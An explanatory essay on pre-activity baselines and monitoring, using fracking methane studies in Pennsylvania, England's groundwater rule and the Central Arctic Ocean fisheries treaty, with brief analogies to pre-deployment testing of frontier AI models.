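# Baselines and monitoring before an activity starts, from Arctic fishing to frontier AI

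## Why a baseline must come before the activity

A baseline is a set of measurements of a system, taken before an activity begins so that people can later tell what the activity changed. For example, a regulator might have groundwater sampled before a company drills for gas. Baselines matter most when officials must write rules before an activity starts and cannot directly count or inspect what they want to protect or control. Governments faced this situation when they banned commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean before any fleet had worked there. They also face it with deep-sea mining, the rollout of new vaccines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), where officials test models before release and some people want to ban systems that nobody has built.

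Once an activity has begun, nobody can measure the conditions that existed before it. Without a baseline, investigators have to reconstruct those conditions from other places or from theory, and the parties can then dispute each reconstruction as well.

### The terms

Shale gas illustrates most of the terms regulators use here. Companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas, a method called hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. People who live nearby worry that methane, the main component of natural gas, will leak into their water wells.

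A *baseline* is a measured description of a system before an activity begins, used to judge later change. The US Geological Survey (USGS) made one by sampling private water wells in Wayne County, Pennsylvania, before gas drilling. In USGS's *Baseline groundwater quality studies find naturally occurring methane*, its scientist Ronald Sloto explains that without such data it would be difficult to determine whether gas production and the chemistry of well water are related. *Monitoring* is repeated measurement by a fixed method to show change over time. Barth-Naftilan, Sohng and Saiers (2018) did this in *Methane in groundwater before, during, and after hydraulic fracturing*, repeatedly sampling monitoring wells beside gas-well pads.

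A *proxy indicator* is something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Chemists cannot watch gas travel through rock, but they can use the carbon isotopes in dissolved methane to help infer whether it formed deep underground or came from microbes near the surface. A *trigger* is an indicator value, set in advance, that obliges someone to act, such as Ohio's action level of 10 milligrams of dissolved methane per litre of water.

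The *precautionary approach* is the principle that protective measures should not be postponed just because full scientific certainty is lacking. The UK Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee reasoned this way when it called for a ban on fracking in all water source protection zones, although the size of the hazards was still uncertain. The principle does not specify how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts, which is also disputed in AI regulation. A *conditional prohibition* is a ban that lasts until stated conditions are met. For example, under the *Infrastructure Act 2015*, a minister may not consent to fracking in England or Wales until satisfied that a list of safeguards is in place, including a groundwater baseline.

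### Comparing two places at two times

A baseline does not by itself reveal what an activity did, because systems also change for other reasons. Ecologists deal with this by measuring two sites twice. One is the site that the activity will affect, the other a similar control site that it will not, and the investigator visits both before the activity and again afterwards. They call this a before-after-control-impact design, or BACI:

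effect = (change at the affected site) − (change at the control site)

Suppose a count of fish falls from 100 to 70 at the affected site and from 90 to 80 at the control site. The affected site would probably have lost 10 fish without the activity, so the BACI estimate of the activity's effect is a loss of 30 − 10 = 20 fish. An investigator without a control site would attribute all 30 to the activity. An investigator without a baseline could only compare 70 with 80 and would estimate a loss of 10, because they couldn't know that the affected site had started with more fish.

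The subtraction assumes what statisticians call parallel trends. As Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, the control group must accurately represent how the affected group would have responded without the impact. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the two sites rose and fell together over several earlier readings. The assumption also depends on the scale. If natural losses are proportional, the control site's fall of 11% implies that the affected site would have dropped to about 89 without the activity, and the estimated effect shrinks to roughly −19. The activity must also not affect the control site. If the boats that fish the affected site also take fish from the control site, the fishing lowers both counts, and the subtraction removes part of the real effect. A single pair of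 sites gives little support for these assumptions, and *Developing a new protocol for monitoring vegetation in limestone pavement* repeats the usual advice to have at least two controls.

Christie and colleagues applied different study designs to the same data, across 49 environmental datasets. For about 30% of the responses measured, whether the effect was statistically significant depended on the design. Results from the before-and-after comparison without a control differed most from the others. But when the team used the earlier readings as a statistical adjustment instead of subtracting them, the before-after-control-impact (BACI) design gave results very close to those from comparing affected and control sites only afterwards. So a baseline does not replace a control, and it is useful mainly where the sites already differed before the activity, which investigators can know only if they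 measured beforehand.

Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems*, pooled 53 experiments on reduced river flow and found effects twice as strong in BACI (before-after-control-impact) designs as in simpler ones. They conclude that simpler designs miss real damage. This is plausible, but they pooled the absolute sizes of effects, and a BACI design subtracts one noisy change from another, so noise alone may produce some large values.

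Few investigators get the chance to use a before-after-control-impact (BACI) design. In *Evidence of the impacts of metal mining*, a survey of research on mines in Arctic and boreal regions, 6 of 585 articles used this design, while 396 compared affected with unaffected samples.

### Methane in Pennsylvania's water wells

The Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation, lies under much of Pennsylvania and parts of neighbouring states. Methane in tap water is not toxic, but it can escape from the tap, collect in a basement and explode. Some methane seeps into the region's groundwater naturally, so a householder who finds it after a company has drilled nearby needs to know how much was there before.

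*Methane contamination of drinking water accompanying gas-well drilling and hydraulic fracturing* (Osborn, Vengosh and colleagues, 2011) reports methane measurements from 60 drinking-water wells in northeastern Pennsylvania and upstate New York. The 26 water wells within one kilometre of a gas well averaged 19.2 milligrams of methane per litre, with a maximum of 64. The other 34 averaged 1.1. Near gas wells, the isotopes also pointed to methane from deep rock, like the gas in the shale. The researchers found no sign of fracturing fluid or deep brine in the water.

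The researchers had a control group but no baseline. The USGS noted in *Dissolved methane in New York groundwater, 1999–2011* that no samples from before development were available for comparison. The figures could therefore reflect leaking gas wells, or gas wells that happened to be where methane was already plentiful. The isotopes suggest a deep source, but deep gas can also rise along natural faults. To establish what was normal, *Evaluation of Methane Sources in Groundwater in Northeastern Pennsylvania* used tests of 1,701 water wells in Susquehanna County, where substantial shale-gas extraction began only in 2006.

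In 2015 Donald Siegel, a hydrogeologist at Syracuse University, and four colleagues published an analysis of a far larger collection of water samples. Chesapeake Energy, one of the biggest US gas producers, had hired contractors to sample household water near sites where it planned to drill, and gave Siegel's team the results from more than 11,000 samples. According to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Study on Water Contamination Under Ethics Review*, the samples dated from June 2009 to November 2011 and came from homes within three-quarters of a mile of the planned wells. Laboratories detected no methane in 75% of the samples. Siegel's team found no statistically significant relationship between methane and distance from existing oil or gas wells.

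These samples were a baseline for Chesapeake's next wells, but Siegel's team used them to compare homes close to existing wells with homes farther away, as Osborn and colleagues had done. The area already had so much gas development that there was often an operating well near a sampled home. The contractors had taken all 11,000 readings a few months before drilling, and the data included none from afterward, so the larger study could not measure change any better than the smaller one.

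The two camps argued instead about who had sampled badly. Siegel objected that the earlier team had gone to places it already knew had a gas problem. Robert Jackson, one of Osborn's co-authors, replied that he wanted to understand the minority of cases where something had gone wrong. Jackson also objected that Chesapeake's contractors had taken water at the tap, some of it already treated, and had caught the gas in an upside-down bottle, a method he considered unreliable. Siegel answered that the procedure followed state guidelines and that sampling at the tap would not lower the readings by much.

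Li, You and colleagues (2016), in *Searching for anomalous methane in shallow groundwater near shale gas wells*, offer the best explanation of why the results differed. They analysed 1,690 samples from five townships in Bradford County, also collected before new wells were drilled. Like Siegel, they found no significant link between methane and shale-gas wells over the whole area. When they split the area in three, they found a link in one part, where methane rose by about 4 parts per billion for every 100 metres closer to a shale-gas well. That increase is far below any level that calls for action. On this account, leaks are rare and local, so their effect is hard to detect among thousands of unaffected samples. Osborn's small sample, by contrast, included the surroundings of Dimock, where investigators had concluded that a few gas wells contaminated 18 water supplies. Li and colleagues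 warn that their correlations do not establish a cause, and they had more than one sample from very few of the water wells.

A dispute over funding disclosure followed. Siegel's paper had acknowledged Chesapeake as the source of the data, but had not mentioned that the company paid him or that one co-author, Bert Smith, had worked there from May 2012 to September 2013. After reporters asked questions, the journal published Siegel, Azzolina and colleagues' *Correction to methane concentrations in water wells* (2015), in which they thank Chesapeake for funding them through their employers and, in Siegel's case, privately. Retraction Watch's *Undisclosed industry funding prompts correction of fracking paper* (2015) reproduces the text. Syracuse University's *Professor Sheds New Light on Fracking Debate* (2015) put Siegel's fee at the equivalent of a month's summer salary for a professor, and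 quoted him as saying that neither the university nor the journal had found fault with his original statement. At a congressional hearing he conceded that the omission was an oversight, but argued that the payment would have been obvious from the authors' affiliations. The journal's publisher rejected that, as Inside Climate News' *Journal Corrects Fracking Study Over Undisclosed Industry Funding* reports.

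The payment does not make the analysis wrong, and the regional result of Li and colleagues agrees with it. But outsiders could not check the analysis by redoing it. Jackson said he had offered to help Chesapeake analyse its data and had no reply. Researchers outside industry also withheld data. Li and colleagues reported that, as of 2016, none of the datasets from Siegel, Osborn's team and Jackson's team had been released in full, because of concerns about homeowners' confidentiality.

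*Frequency Analysis of Failure Scenarios from Shale Gas Development* attributes the persistence of the debate mostly to a lack of baseline data. Barth-Naftilan and colleagues, who did sample groundwater before, during and after shale gas development, recorded previously undocumented responses to drilling and to a breach in a gas well's casing.

### England's twelve-month rule

Pennsylvania's gas companies had their own reason to sample before drilling, because the results went to the state regulator and protected the company if a neighbour later complained. Li and colleagues point out that a company therefore gains little by making its early readings look too low. In England and Wales, the Infrastructure Act requires a ban on fracking at depths of less than 1,000 metres. To frack deeper rock, a company needs consent from a minister, who must be satisfied that the level of methane in groundwater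 "has, or will have, been monitored" in the 12 months before fracking begins. A full year is a sensible minimum, since methane in a household well can vary severalfold with the season and with how hard the owner pumps.

The rule guarantees the "before" reading that Osborn and colleagues lacked. It leaves much else to the environmental permit and any further conditions the minister attaches. The section requires methane to be measured but sets no level that would block consent. It does not require a control site, or groundwater readings after fracking starts. Companies must arrange to publish their monitoring of methane in the air, but the section does not require this for groundwater, where the Pennsylvania dispute arose. It covers only operations that use more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid at each stage or more than 10,000 in total.

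### Shifting baselines

Even a baseline measured before an activity starts may describe a system that people altered long ago. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem the shifting baseline syndrome in a short 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. Stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation begins work, so it measures decline from a lower level. If a stock falls by 20% in each of three generations, it shrinks by nearly half overall, but each generation sees only a 20% decline.

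In Bradford County, 13 of the 15 conventional gas wells that Li and colleagues matched with water samples dated from between 1932 and 1983 and had been abandoned. Across the whole area, methane in the groundwater was higher closer to the conventional wells. If some of these wells leak, a survey taken just before shale drilling would record the leaked methane as natural background. Someone therefore has to decide which earlier state counts as the baseline, and a company that will be held responsible for later damage has an incentive to prefer a late date.

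### Why some things resist direct measurement

Groundwater can at least be sampled wherever someone has sunk a well. Regulators often cannot survey what they need to measure, for one of three reasons. It may be physically out of reach, like fish under sea ice. Its owner may control access, as Chesapeake did with its samples. Or it may not exist yet, like a leak from a gas well that no one has drilled.

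The remedy depends on why the object cannot be measured. If it is out of reach, better instruments and proxy indicators help. If its owner refuses access, a regulator needs a legal right of access or an agreement to share data. If it does not yet exist, neither instruments nor legal rights will help, so officials have to study its predecessors, permit a small trial or withhold permission.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as one that can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of data to produce a file of numbers, the model's weights. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release to users. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model inside the company, often before any public release.

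Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a frontier AI model thousands of times from anywhere, whereas a biologist cannot repeat tests on a fish stock in this way. Unless the developer publishes the weights, however, it controls access, so outsiders can test only the version it provides, for as long as it provides it, and cannot observe internal deployment. Nobody can test a model that has not been trained yet, so legislators who want rules in place for the next generation of models can study only the present one.

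Even with full access to a model, nobody can reliably tell from its weights what it will do in every situation, so evaluators give it tasks and treat the results as proxies for how it will behave in use. If a company's staff have already worked with the model for months, a test just before public release also comes too late to serve as a baseline, at least for any harm that internal use could cause.

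### What finding nothing proves

Evaluators of AI models, like groundwater chemists, often report that they looked for something and did not find it. That result is more reassuring the more times they looked. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

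After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a product used a million times a day would have 10,000 events daily. Evaluators would need 30,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

Before 2013, for example, Pennsylvania's regulator had cited 16 gas wells, or 0.24%, for letting gas migrate into groundwater, according to state records that Li and colleagues reference. An inspector who picked 300 wells at random would have had a 49% chance of picking none of the 16.

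The bound also assumes that the test would detect the event if it occurred. The laboratories behind the Bradford County data had three different reporting limits, of 1, 5 and 26 parts per billion, so "no methane detected" could mean less than 1 part per billion or nearly 26. Some events also happen without the activity, as illnesses do without a vaccine. Investigators then have to compare their count with the number they would expect anyway, not with zero.

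Trials can easily fail to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question to an AI model may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The trials also have to resemble real use. If evaluators ask a model plain questions for an afternoon, and users later spend weeks coaxing it with tools the evaluators never connected, 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate for plain questions but not on the rate for those users.

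## The Central Arctic Ocean: fishing barred before it began

Nobody has ever fished commercially in the international waters around the North Pole. Until recently, sea ice covered them all year, for as far back as records go. As the Arctic warms, a large part of the area is now open water for some of each year, and fishing vessels could reach it. Nine countries and the European Union have agreed to keep their commercial fleets out for now under the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, usually called the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement (CAOFA). It is probably the clearest case of governments restricting an activity before it started, although its legal text is looser than an outright ban.

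### From a declaration to a treaty

The area is a single stretch of high seas of about 2.8 million square kilometres, somewhat larger than the Mediterranean. The fishing zones of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States surround it. On the high seas, vessels of any country may fish unless their own government has accepted rules that stop them. The five coastal states could therefore stop their own fleets from fishing there, but not the fleets of other countries.

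In *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (2026), David Balton, the American diplomat who chaired the negotiations, traces the treaty to 2008, when the US Congress passed and President George W. Bush signed a resolution calling for one. He describes two rounds of talks under President Obama. In the first, the five coastal states agreed on a common position, and on 16 July 2015 they signed a declaration in Oslo against unregulated fishing in the area. The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025) classes the declaration as soft law, a political commitment that no court would enforce.

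China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union, whose fleets might travel to fish there, joined the second round of talks. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the ten parties held seven negotiating sessions from December 2015. The ministry says they met because the loss of ice had expanded the waters where fishing could take place, and governments feared damage to stocks and ecosystems.

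All ten signed the treaty on 3 October 2018 in Ilulissat, Greenland. It could enter into force only 30 days after all ten had ratified it, and did so on 25 June 2021. This condition let any of the ten delay the treaty, but it also meant that none had to restrain its fleet while another remained free to fish.

### What Article 3 permits

Under Article 3 of the agreement, a party may authorise its vessels to fish commercially in the area only under one of two sets of rules. The first is conservation measures adopted by a regional fisheries management organisation, a body through which governments set catch limits and other rules for a stretch of sea. The organisation may already exist or be created later, but it must operate under international law and to recognised standards. The second is interim measures that the ten parties adopt themselves.

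Each party, as a flag state (the state where a vessel is registered), must withhold permission from its own vessels. The parties do not patrol the area together. Vessels registered elsewhere are not bound, though the parties promise to deter them by lawful means if they undermine the treaty. The treaty defines "fishing" broadly, to include searching for fish. "Fish" includes molluscs and crustaceans but excludes sedentary species, such as clams, which the law of the sea reserves to the coastal state whose continental shelf they live on.

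Balton calls this arrangement a moratorium. WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean, a source of hope* calls it a "16-year pause", and *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement meeting ends with step forward for conservation* (2024), from the Canadian conservation group Oceans North, says the treaty commits the parties to no commercial fishing until at least 2037. The treaty sets no date before which commercial fishing is barred, though these descriptions fit what has happened so far. The 16 years are the treaty's initial term. Fishing could lawfully begin sooner if the right body adopted rules for it, and the restriction could also last well beyond 2037. "Conditional prohibition" is more accurate, because the fleets cannot fish there until the rules they would need are adopted.

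The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) already has authority over part of the area. Five of its six members are also parties to the Arctic treaty: the European Union, Denmark (for the Faroe Islands and Greenland), Iceland, Norway and Russia. The sixth, the United Kingdom, attended the treaty meeting of June 2025 as an observer. Read literally, Article 3 would let those five parties send vessels to fish there under NEAFC measures, on which Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and the United States would have no vote. It is the only part of the area where commercial fishing could open without the agreement of all ten parties, although NEAFC would have to manage the stocks sustainably and the treaty's preamble stresses the need to coordinate with NEAFC.

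At their June 2025 meeting, the parties told their chairperson to work out a way of cooperating with NEAFC's president on rules for the overlap, according to the official report, CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025).

### How the restriction could end

Article 5 of the agreement sets out the steps towards a commercial fishery in a fixed order. The parties first review the scientific evidence, including findings from their joint research programme, and consider whether the distribution, migration and abundance of fish would support sustainable fishing. On that basis they decide whether to start negotiating a new regional fisheries organisation for the area. They cannot adopt interim measures that allow commercial fishing until those negotiations are under way and they have agreed on mechanisms to keep the stocks sustainable.

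Article 5 does not specify a minimum stock size, how many years of surveys are enough, or how certain the scientists must be. It has no trigger like Ohio's action level for methane, so the parties need not open the area however many fish they find. This was reasonable in 2018 because nobody knew enough about the ecosystem to choose a sensible threshold. But a government hoping to fish cannot find out in advance what evidence would satisfy the others, and one that never wants a fishery can always ask for another survey.

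The voting rule makes such delay easy, because any of the ten parties can block interim measures for commercial fishing. The parties decide questions of substance by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any formal objection, and a question counts as one of substance if any party considers it so.

After its initial 16 years, the treaty continues for successive five-year periods unless any party objects, either at the last meeting before the term expires or in writing to Canada, the depositary, at least six months before expiry. For the first term, the written deadline falls in December 2036. Any single party can therefore end the treaty for everybody in 2037, just as it can block the parties from opening a commercial fishery under the treaty until then. As 2037 approaches, a government that wants to fish can ask for progress towards a fishery in return for not objecting.

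A party can also leave at any time by giving six months' notice. Its withdrawal would free only its own vessels, and the other nine parties would still be bound. They might not keep their own boats from fishing, though, if a former partner had started.

If the treaty lapsed, the parties would still have general duties under the law of the sea to conserve and cooperate, as they acknowledge in Article 14. They have also promised an orderly handover if a new fisheries organisation replaces the treaty. But the general duties are much weaker than Article 3, which bars the parties' vessels from fishing commercially until rules are in place.

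### Exploratory fishing

The treaty allows exploratory fishing as a step between a complete closure and a commercial fishery. It defines this as fishing that contributes scientific data to help assess whether a future commercial fishery would be sustainable and feasible. Under Article 3, a party may authorise exploratory fishing only under measures that all the parties have adopted together. The agreement required them to adopt these measures within three years of its entry into force, by June 2024.

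The treaty sets minimum requirements for those measures. Exploratory fishing must not undermine the treaty's objective, and the measures must limit its duration, scope and scale so that it does little harm to stocks and ecosystems. The fishing must follow the parties' data-sharing protocol and be based on sound science that fits the joint research programme. Before authorising a voyage, a government must notify the other parties and let them comment. It must then monitor the vessel and report the results.

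The other parties may comment on a plan, but the treaty text does not give them the right to reject it. The definition also does not cover what happens to the catch. If the crew may sell it, a government could in effect run a small commercial fishery and call it exploration, so the detailed measures matter a great deal.

The parties have not agreed on rules for exploratory fishing. A meeting in Incheon, South Korea, in June 2024, two weeks before the deadline, ended without a deal. Before the meeting, WWF's governance specialist Jan Dusík argued in *Crunch time for Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries* (2024) that the parties should design the rules well even if consensus took longer. He also asked them to set aside the most sensitive parts of the ocean first, because even exploratory fishing might do irreparable damage there. WWF's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait* points out that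 exploratory fishing was the kind that mattered, since no other kind could be allowed in the near future.

A year later, in Tromsø, Norway, the draft was still full of square brackets, which negotiators put around wording they have not accepted. The head of the working group, Adam Burns of Canada, suggested that delegates set the text aside for a while and discuss four broad questions. According to CAOFA, the first was how parties should review, comment on and approve each other's fishing plans. That question included approval, although the treaty itself requires only a chance to comment.

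The second question concerned vulnerable marine ecosystems, such as coral or sponge beds that take decades to recover from a trawl. Delegates had to settle how much coral in the net counts as hitting one, and what a vessel must do when that happens. The third question concerned monitoring and compliance, including whether inspectors from one country may board another country's vessel on the high seas. The last was what vessels must report. The working group made some progress on the text but had nothing ready to put forward for adoption. The parties agreed to continue working and to try to adopt measures by their next meeting.

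Some parties thought the work might go faster if they moved certain matters into separate measures, but the rules letting vessels in could then be finished before the rules protecting the seabed. WWF wanted the two sets of rules developed together. Both positions are reasonable. A package is harder to finish, but once one half is in force, the parties have less reason to complete the other.

The working group met again in Tokyo from 3 to 5 February 2026. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026), which represents Inuit across the Arctic, took part through the delegations of the United States, Canada and Denmark. Before the full meeting in Brussels that June, WWF wrote that the parties still had not agreed on the conditions.

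The parties met in Brussels from 16 to 18 June 2026 and again did not adopt the measures. A short notice in Japanese from Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, *中央北極海公海無規制漁業防止協定 第５回締約国会合の結果について*, reports this outcome and says that talks will continue towards the next meeting, planned for 2028. Unless the parties meet sooner, the measures will be at least four years late. They had been meeting every year since 2022, so the two-year gap also removes some of the pressure to finish.

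### What the missed deadline changes

The delay has not opened the ocean to exploratory fishing, because no party may authorise it until the measures are adopted. The treaty sets no penalty for missing the deadline. If it had instead allowed exploratory fishing after three years unless the parties adopted restrictions, the failure in Incheon would have opened the ocean.

That default also affects the bargaining, because a government content with no fishing loses nothing when talks stall, while one that wants to send a vessel needs nine others to accept a text. The published record does not show which parties are holding out or over what, and rules on boarding another country's ships are hard to agree on anywhere, so it would be wrong to assume that anyone is stalling on purpose.

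The delay limits what the parties can learn. Exploratory fishing is meant to find out whether a commercial fishery is feasible, which scientific cruises are not designed to do. The parties can still learn something, because they may catch fish for research. Article 3 requires that these catches not undermine the restrictions on fishing, but it only encourages governments to tell each other about their plans. This is a weakness in the agreement. The longer exploratory fishing stays barred, the more tempted an impatient government will be to call a fishing trip research, and the other parties would have had no formal chance to comment before the ship sailed.

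### Why ten rivals agreed

Balton has called the treaty perhaps the best example of the precautionary approach he has seen in international law. He took part in the negotiations, so he knows them well but also has an interest in how the treaty is judged. The precautionary approach alone cannot explain the treaty. Governments had already written that approach into a 1995 United Nations agreement on fish stocks, yet they have seldom used it to close a fishery before it started, so something else about the Arctic must have been unusual.

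Balton also describes what each side gained. The United States extended to the high seas the kind of management it uses off Alaska and helped limit the presence of foreign vessels in the region. China, Japan and South Korea, which have no Arctic coast, won recognition as Arctic players. Nobody had to give up fishing there for good, because the treaty leaves open the possibility of a future fishery.

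The point about recognition is plausible, at least for China. China hosted the treaty's scientific meeting in Hangzhou in March 2026. *Our country first hosted the scientific coordination mechanism meeting* (2026), a report from the news aggregator gmt8press, presented the treaty as the only international mechanism in the Arctic where China takes decisions by consensus. The sourcing is thin, but the claim fits China's formal position. China is only an observer in the Arctic Council, the region's main forum, but it has the same veto as Russia or the United States under the fisheries treaty.

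Balton believes the negotiations would have failed without Indigenous representatives, scientists, industry leaders and environmental groups. This claim is harder to assess. These groups may well have improved the text, and the treaty provides for Indigenous knowledge and participation. But their involvement does not obviously explain why governments with distant-water fleets were willing to sign.

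The consensus rule probably helps to explain why Russia kept attending meetings after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the Arctic Council scaled back its work. A party that stays away cannot object, so it gives up its veto for that meeting. Russian experts have attended each time, which Balton rightly regards as remarkable. The talks less clearly show willingness to compromise, since the one substantial set of rules with a deadline remains unfinished after five meetings.

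### The objection that the ban cost nothing

The sceptics' best argument is in the treaty's preamble, where the parties state their belief that commercial fishing is "unlikely to become viable" in the area in the near future. On this reading, they gave up something none of them had or expected to have soon, so the treaty is weak evidence of whether governments would show restraint when they had more to lose.

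The behaviour of some of the same governments further south supports this. Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic are valuable, and the stock is in a critical state after years of overfishing. For 2026, Russia unilaterally set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total allowable catch, the overall cap for the stock. The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026) reports that the other NEAFC members then agreed, over Russia's objection, to limit its catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above that limit. Five of the parties to the Arctic treaty are involved in this dispute. The war in Ukraine cannot fully explain it, because the same governments have continued to meet about the Arctic during the war. The more obvious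 difference is that the North-East Atlantic has a valuable mackerel stock to divide.

The reply is that low stakes are a reason to act early. Suppose *p* is the chance that fishing becomes viable during the treaty's term. If it does, the restriction avoids damage worth *B* and costs the fleets *C* in lost or postponed profit. Negotiating and running the treaty costs *F* in any case. Then:

expected net benefit = *p*(*B* − *C*) − *F*

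A low probability of fishing, *p*, does not by itself make the treaty a bad bargain. It makes the expected sacrifice, *pC*, small, as the sceptics say, but it shrinks the expected benefit, *pB*, in the same proportion. With invented figures of *B* = 100, *C* = 40 and *F* = 1, the treaty is worth 29 if *p* is 50% and still worth 2 if *p* is 5%. It stops being worthwhile only when *p* falls below about 1.7%, because the expected gain then no longer covers the diplomats' time, *F*.

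The chance of getting ten signatures changes more with *p*. Before a fishery exists, no company has bought ice-strengthened trawlers for it, no port depends on the catch and no government has a historic share to defend. Each of these later becomes a reason to refuse. Governments had seen this in the central Bering Sea, where fleets from several countries fished pollock in a pocket of international waters during the 1980s, taking more than a million tonnes a year at the peak. The stock collapsed before governments agreed on a treaty in 1994, and the fishery has not reopened. Five of that treaty's six parties (China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) later signed the Arctic agreement.

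The reply explains why 2018 was a good time to sign, but it does not show that the restriction will hold if the fish arrive. The parties may also have been wrong about how distant that prospect is. Saving Seafood, a news aggregator, quotes a Russian fisheries official named Sokolov as saying that there seem to be stocks of Arctic cod in the Arctic Ocean, denser towards the polar ice, and that fishing there may be commercially attractive. This is one official's remark, not a stock survey, but if he is right, *p* is higher than the preamble implies, and some party may find the first season's catch worth giving six months' notice.

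On balance, the objection limits what we can infer from the treaty but does not make the treaty pointless. The ten governments showed that rivals will bind themselves while an activity is still unprofitable, and the default they chose has kept the area closed through two years of missed deadlines. But they have not yet had to turn away a fleet that wanted to fish there, which seriously limits the treaty's use as a model for industries that already have wealthy incumbents, such as AI.

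## The Central Arctic Ocean: measuring fish under ice and sharing the data

Before the ten parties to the Arctic fisheries treaty can open the central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing, they have to judge whether its fish could support a fishery. Nobody knows how many fish there are. Ice still covers much of the area all year, only icebreakers can reach those parts, and trawling among ice floes is difficult and expensive.

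In October 2017, a month before diplomats agreed on the treaty's text, 24 scientists and officials met in Ottawa to plan the research. All ten parties except Denmark, Japan and Russia sent people. The *Final Report of the Fifth Meeting of Scientific Experts on Fish Stocks* (2018), published the following April, set out the plan.

### A snapshot, then repeated measurement

The experts proposed two phases. In the mapping phase, lasting one to three years, ships from all the parties would sample as much of the area as they could to find out which species live where. These results would be the baseline. In the monitoring phase, scientists would follow a set of indicators from year to year and map an area again if the indicators suggested a change.

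A snapshot can show the distribution of a species and its relative abundance, meaning whether there are more of them in one place than in another. The experts warned that one to three years would be too short to estimate total abundance or replacement rates, the rates at which young fish replace those that die. The standard equation for a fish survey shows why total abundance is so much harder to get:

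catch = *q* × effort × abundance

Effort is how long the crew tows the net, and *q*, the catchability, is the share of the fish present that one unit of effort catches. Ten fish in the net could mean 20 in the water or 2,000, depending on *q*, which is hard to measure. But if two crews tow the same gear for the same time, *q* cancels out when their catches are compared. If one crew catches three times as many fish as the other, its patch of water probably holds three times as many.

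To set a catch limit, a government needs to know how many fish there are and how fast they are replaced, so the parties could not judge from mapping alone whether fishing would be sustainable. The experts saw mapping as a way to decide what to do next. If scientists found plenty of a species worth catching, they would start collecting data for a full stock assessment. If they found little, environmental measurements and an occasional fish survey would be enough.

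The area is too large to sample evenly, so the experts gave priority to places with little existing information, heavy ice loss and a seabed shallow enough for bottom fishing, such as the Chukchi Borderland on the Pacific side. They also wanted to survey the open water above the deep basins, where they knew virtually nothing about the fish. Ships would work when the ice was at its minimum. Where possible, crews would check the seabed with a camera before lowering a bottom trawl, to avoid destroying the corals and sponges they were surveying.

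Every crew would have to record its gear, towing time, position and depth, and the number and weight of each species caught, since nobody can compare catches without knowing the fishing effort. A second tier covered the length, age, sex and maturity of individual fish, and the temperature and salinity of the water. A third covered food webs and genetics.

Although monitoring is the second phase of the plan, the experts wanted it to start immediately. The Arctic is warming with or without fishing, so a single set of measurements would soon be out of date. Several years of readings before any fleet arrives would show how fast the ecosystem was already changing. This matters more here than it did for Pennsylvania's water wells, because the Central Arctic Ocean has no comparable site to serve as a control.

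### Ten indicators in place of a fish count

Without regular fish surveys, monitoring must rely mostly on proxy indicators. The experts ranked ten indicators by how useful each would be for detecting changes in fish. They then scored how well existing programmes covered each one in the high seas and at the two main gateways to the Arctic Ocean. The Atlantic gateway is the Barents Sea and the northern Greenland Sea, and the Pacific gateway is the Bering Strait and the northern Bering and Chukchi seas. A score of 0 means no sampling, 1 poor coverage, 2 moderate and 3 good.

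| Rank | Indicator | What a change could mean | High seas | Atlantic gateway | Pacific gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where potential commercial fish and shellfish live | Species are moving north | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Position signals from fishing vessels | Fleets are following fish north | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Marine mammals and seabirds | Their prey has become more or less plentiful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
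| 4 | Zooplankton, including fish eggs and larvae | The food web is shifting, or fish are breeding nearby | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Deep scattering layer (mid-water animals that reflect sound) | There are more or fewer small fish, squid and plankton | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Growth of algae | There is more or less food at the base of the food web | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Sea ice | Feeding and spawning habitat is changing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
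| 8 | Currents through the gateways | More warm water and drifting animals are entering | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Temperature | Southern species can tolerate the water | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | Acidification | The food web may suffer | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are the participants' judgements from 2017. In the high seas, only sea ice scored 3, largely because satellites can observe it, while fish scored 0. Coverage there is best for indicators only indirectly related to fish. Less ice and warmer water make it easier for southern species to move in, but they are not evidence that any have.

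This is why the experts wanted to watch for change at the gateways. Water flowing north through them carries heat, nutrients and plankton, and fish may spread the same way. Norway and Russia already survey the Barents Sea, and American scientists regularly assess stocks in parts of the Bering Sea. If cod or pollock were moving north, those surveys would probably detect it first.

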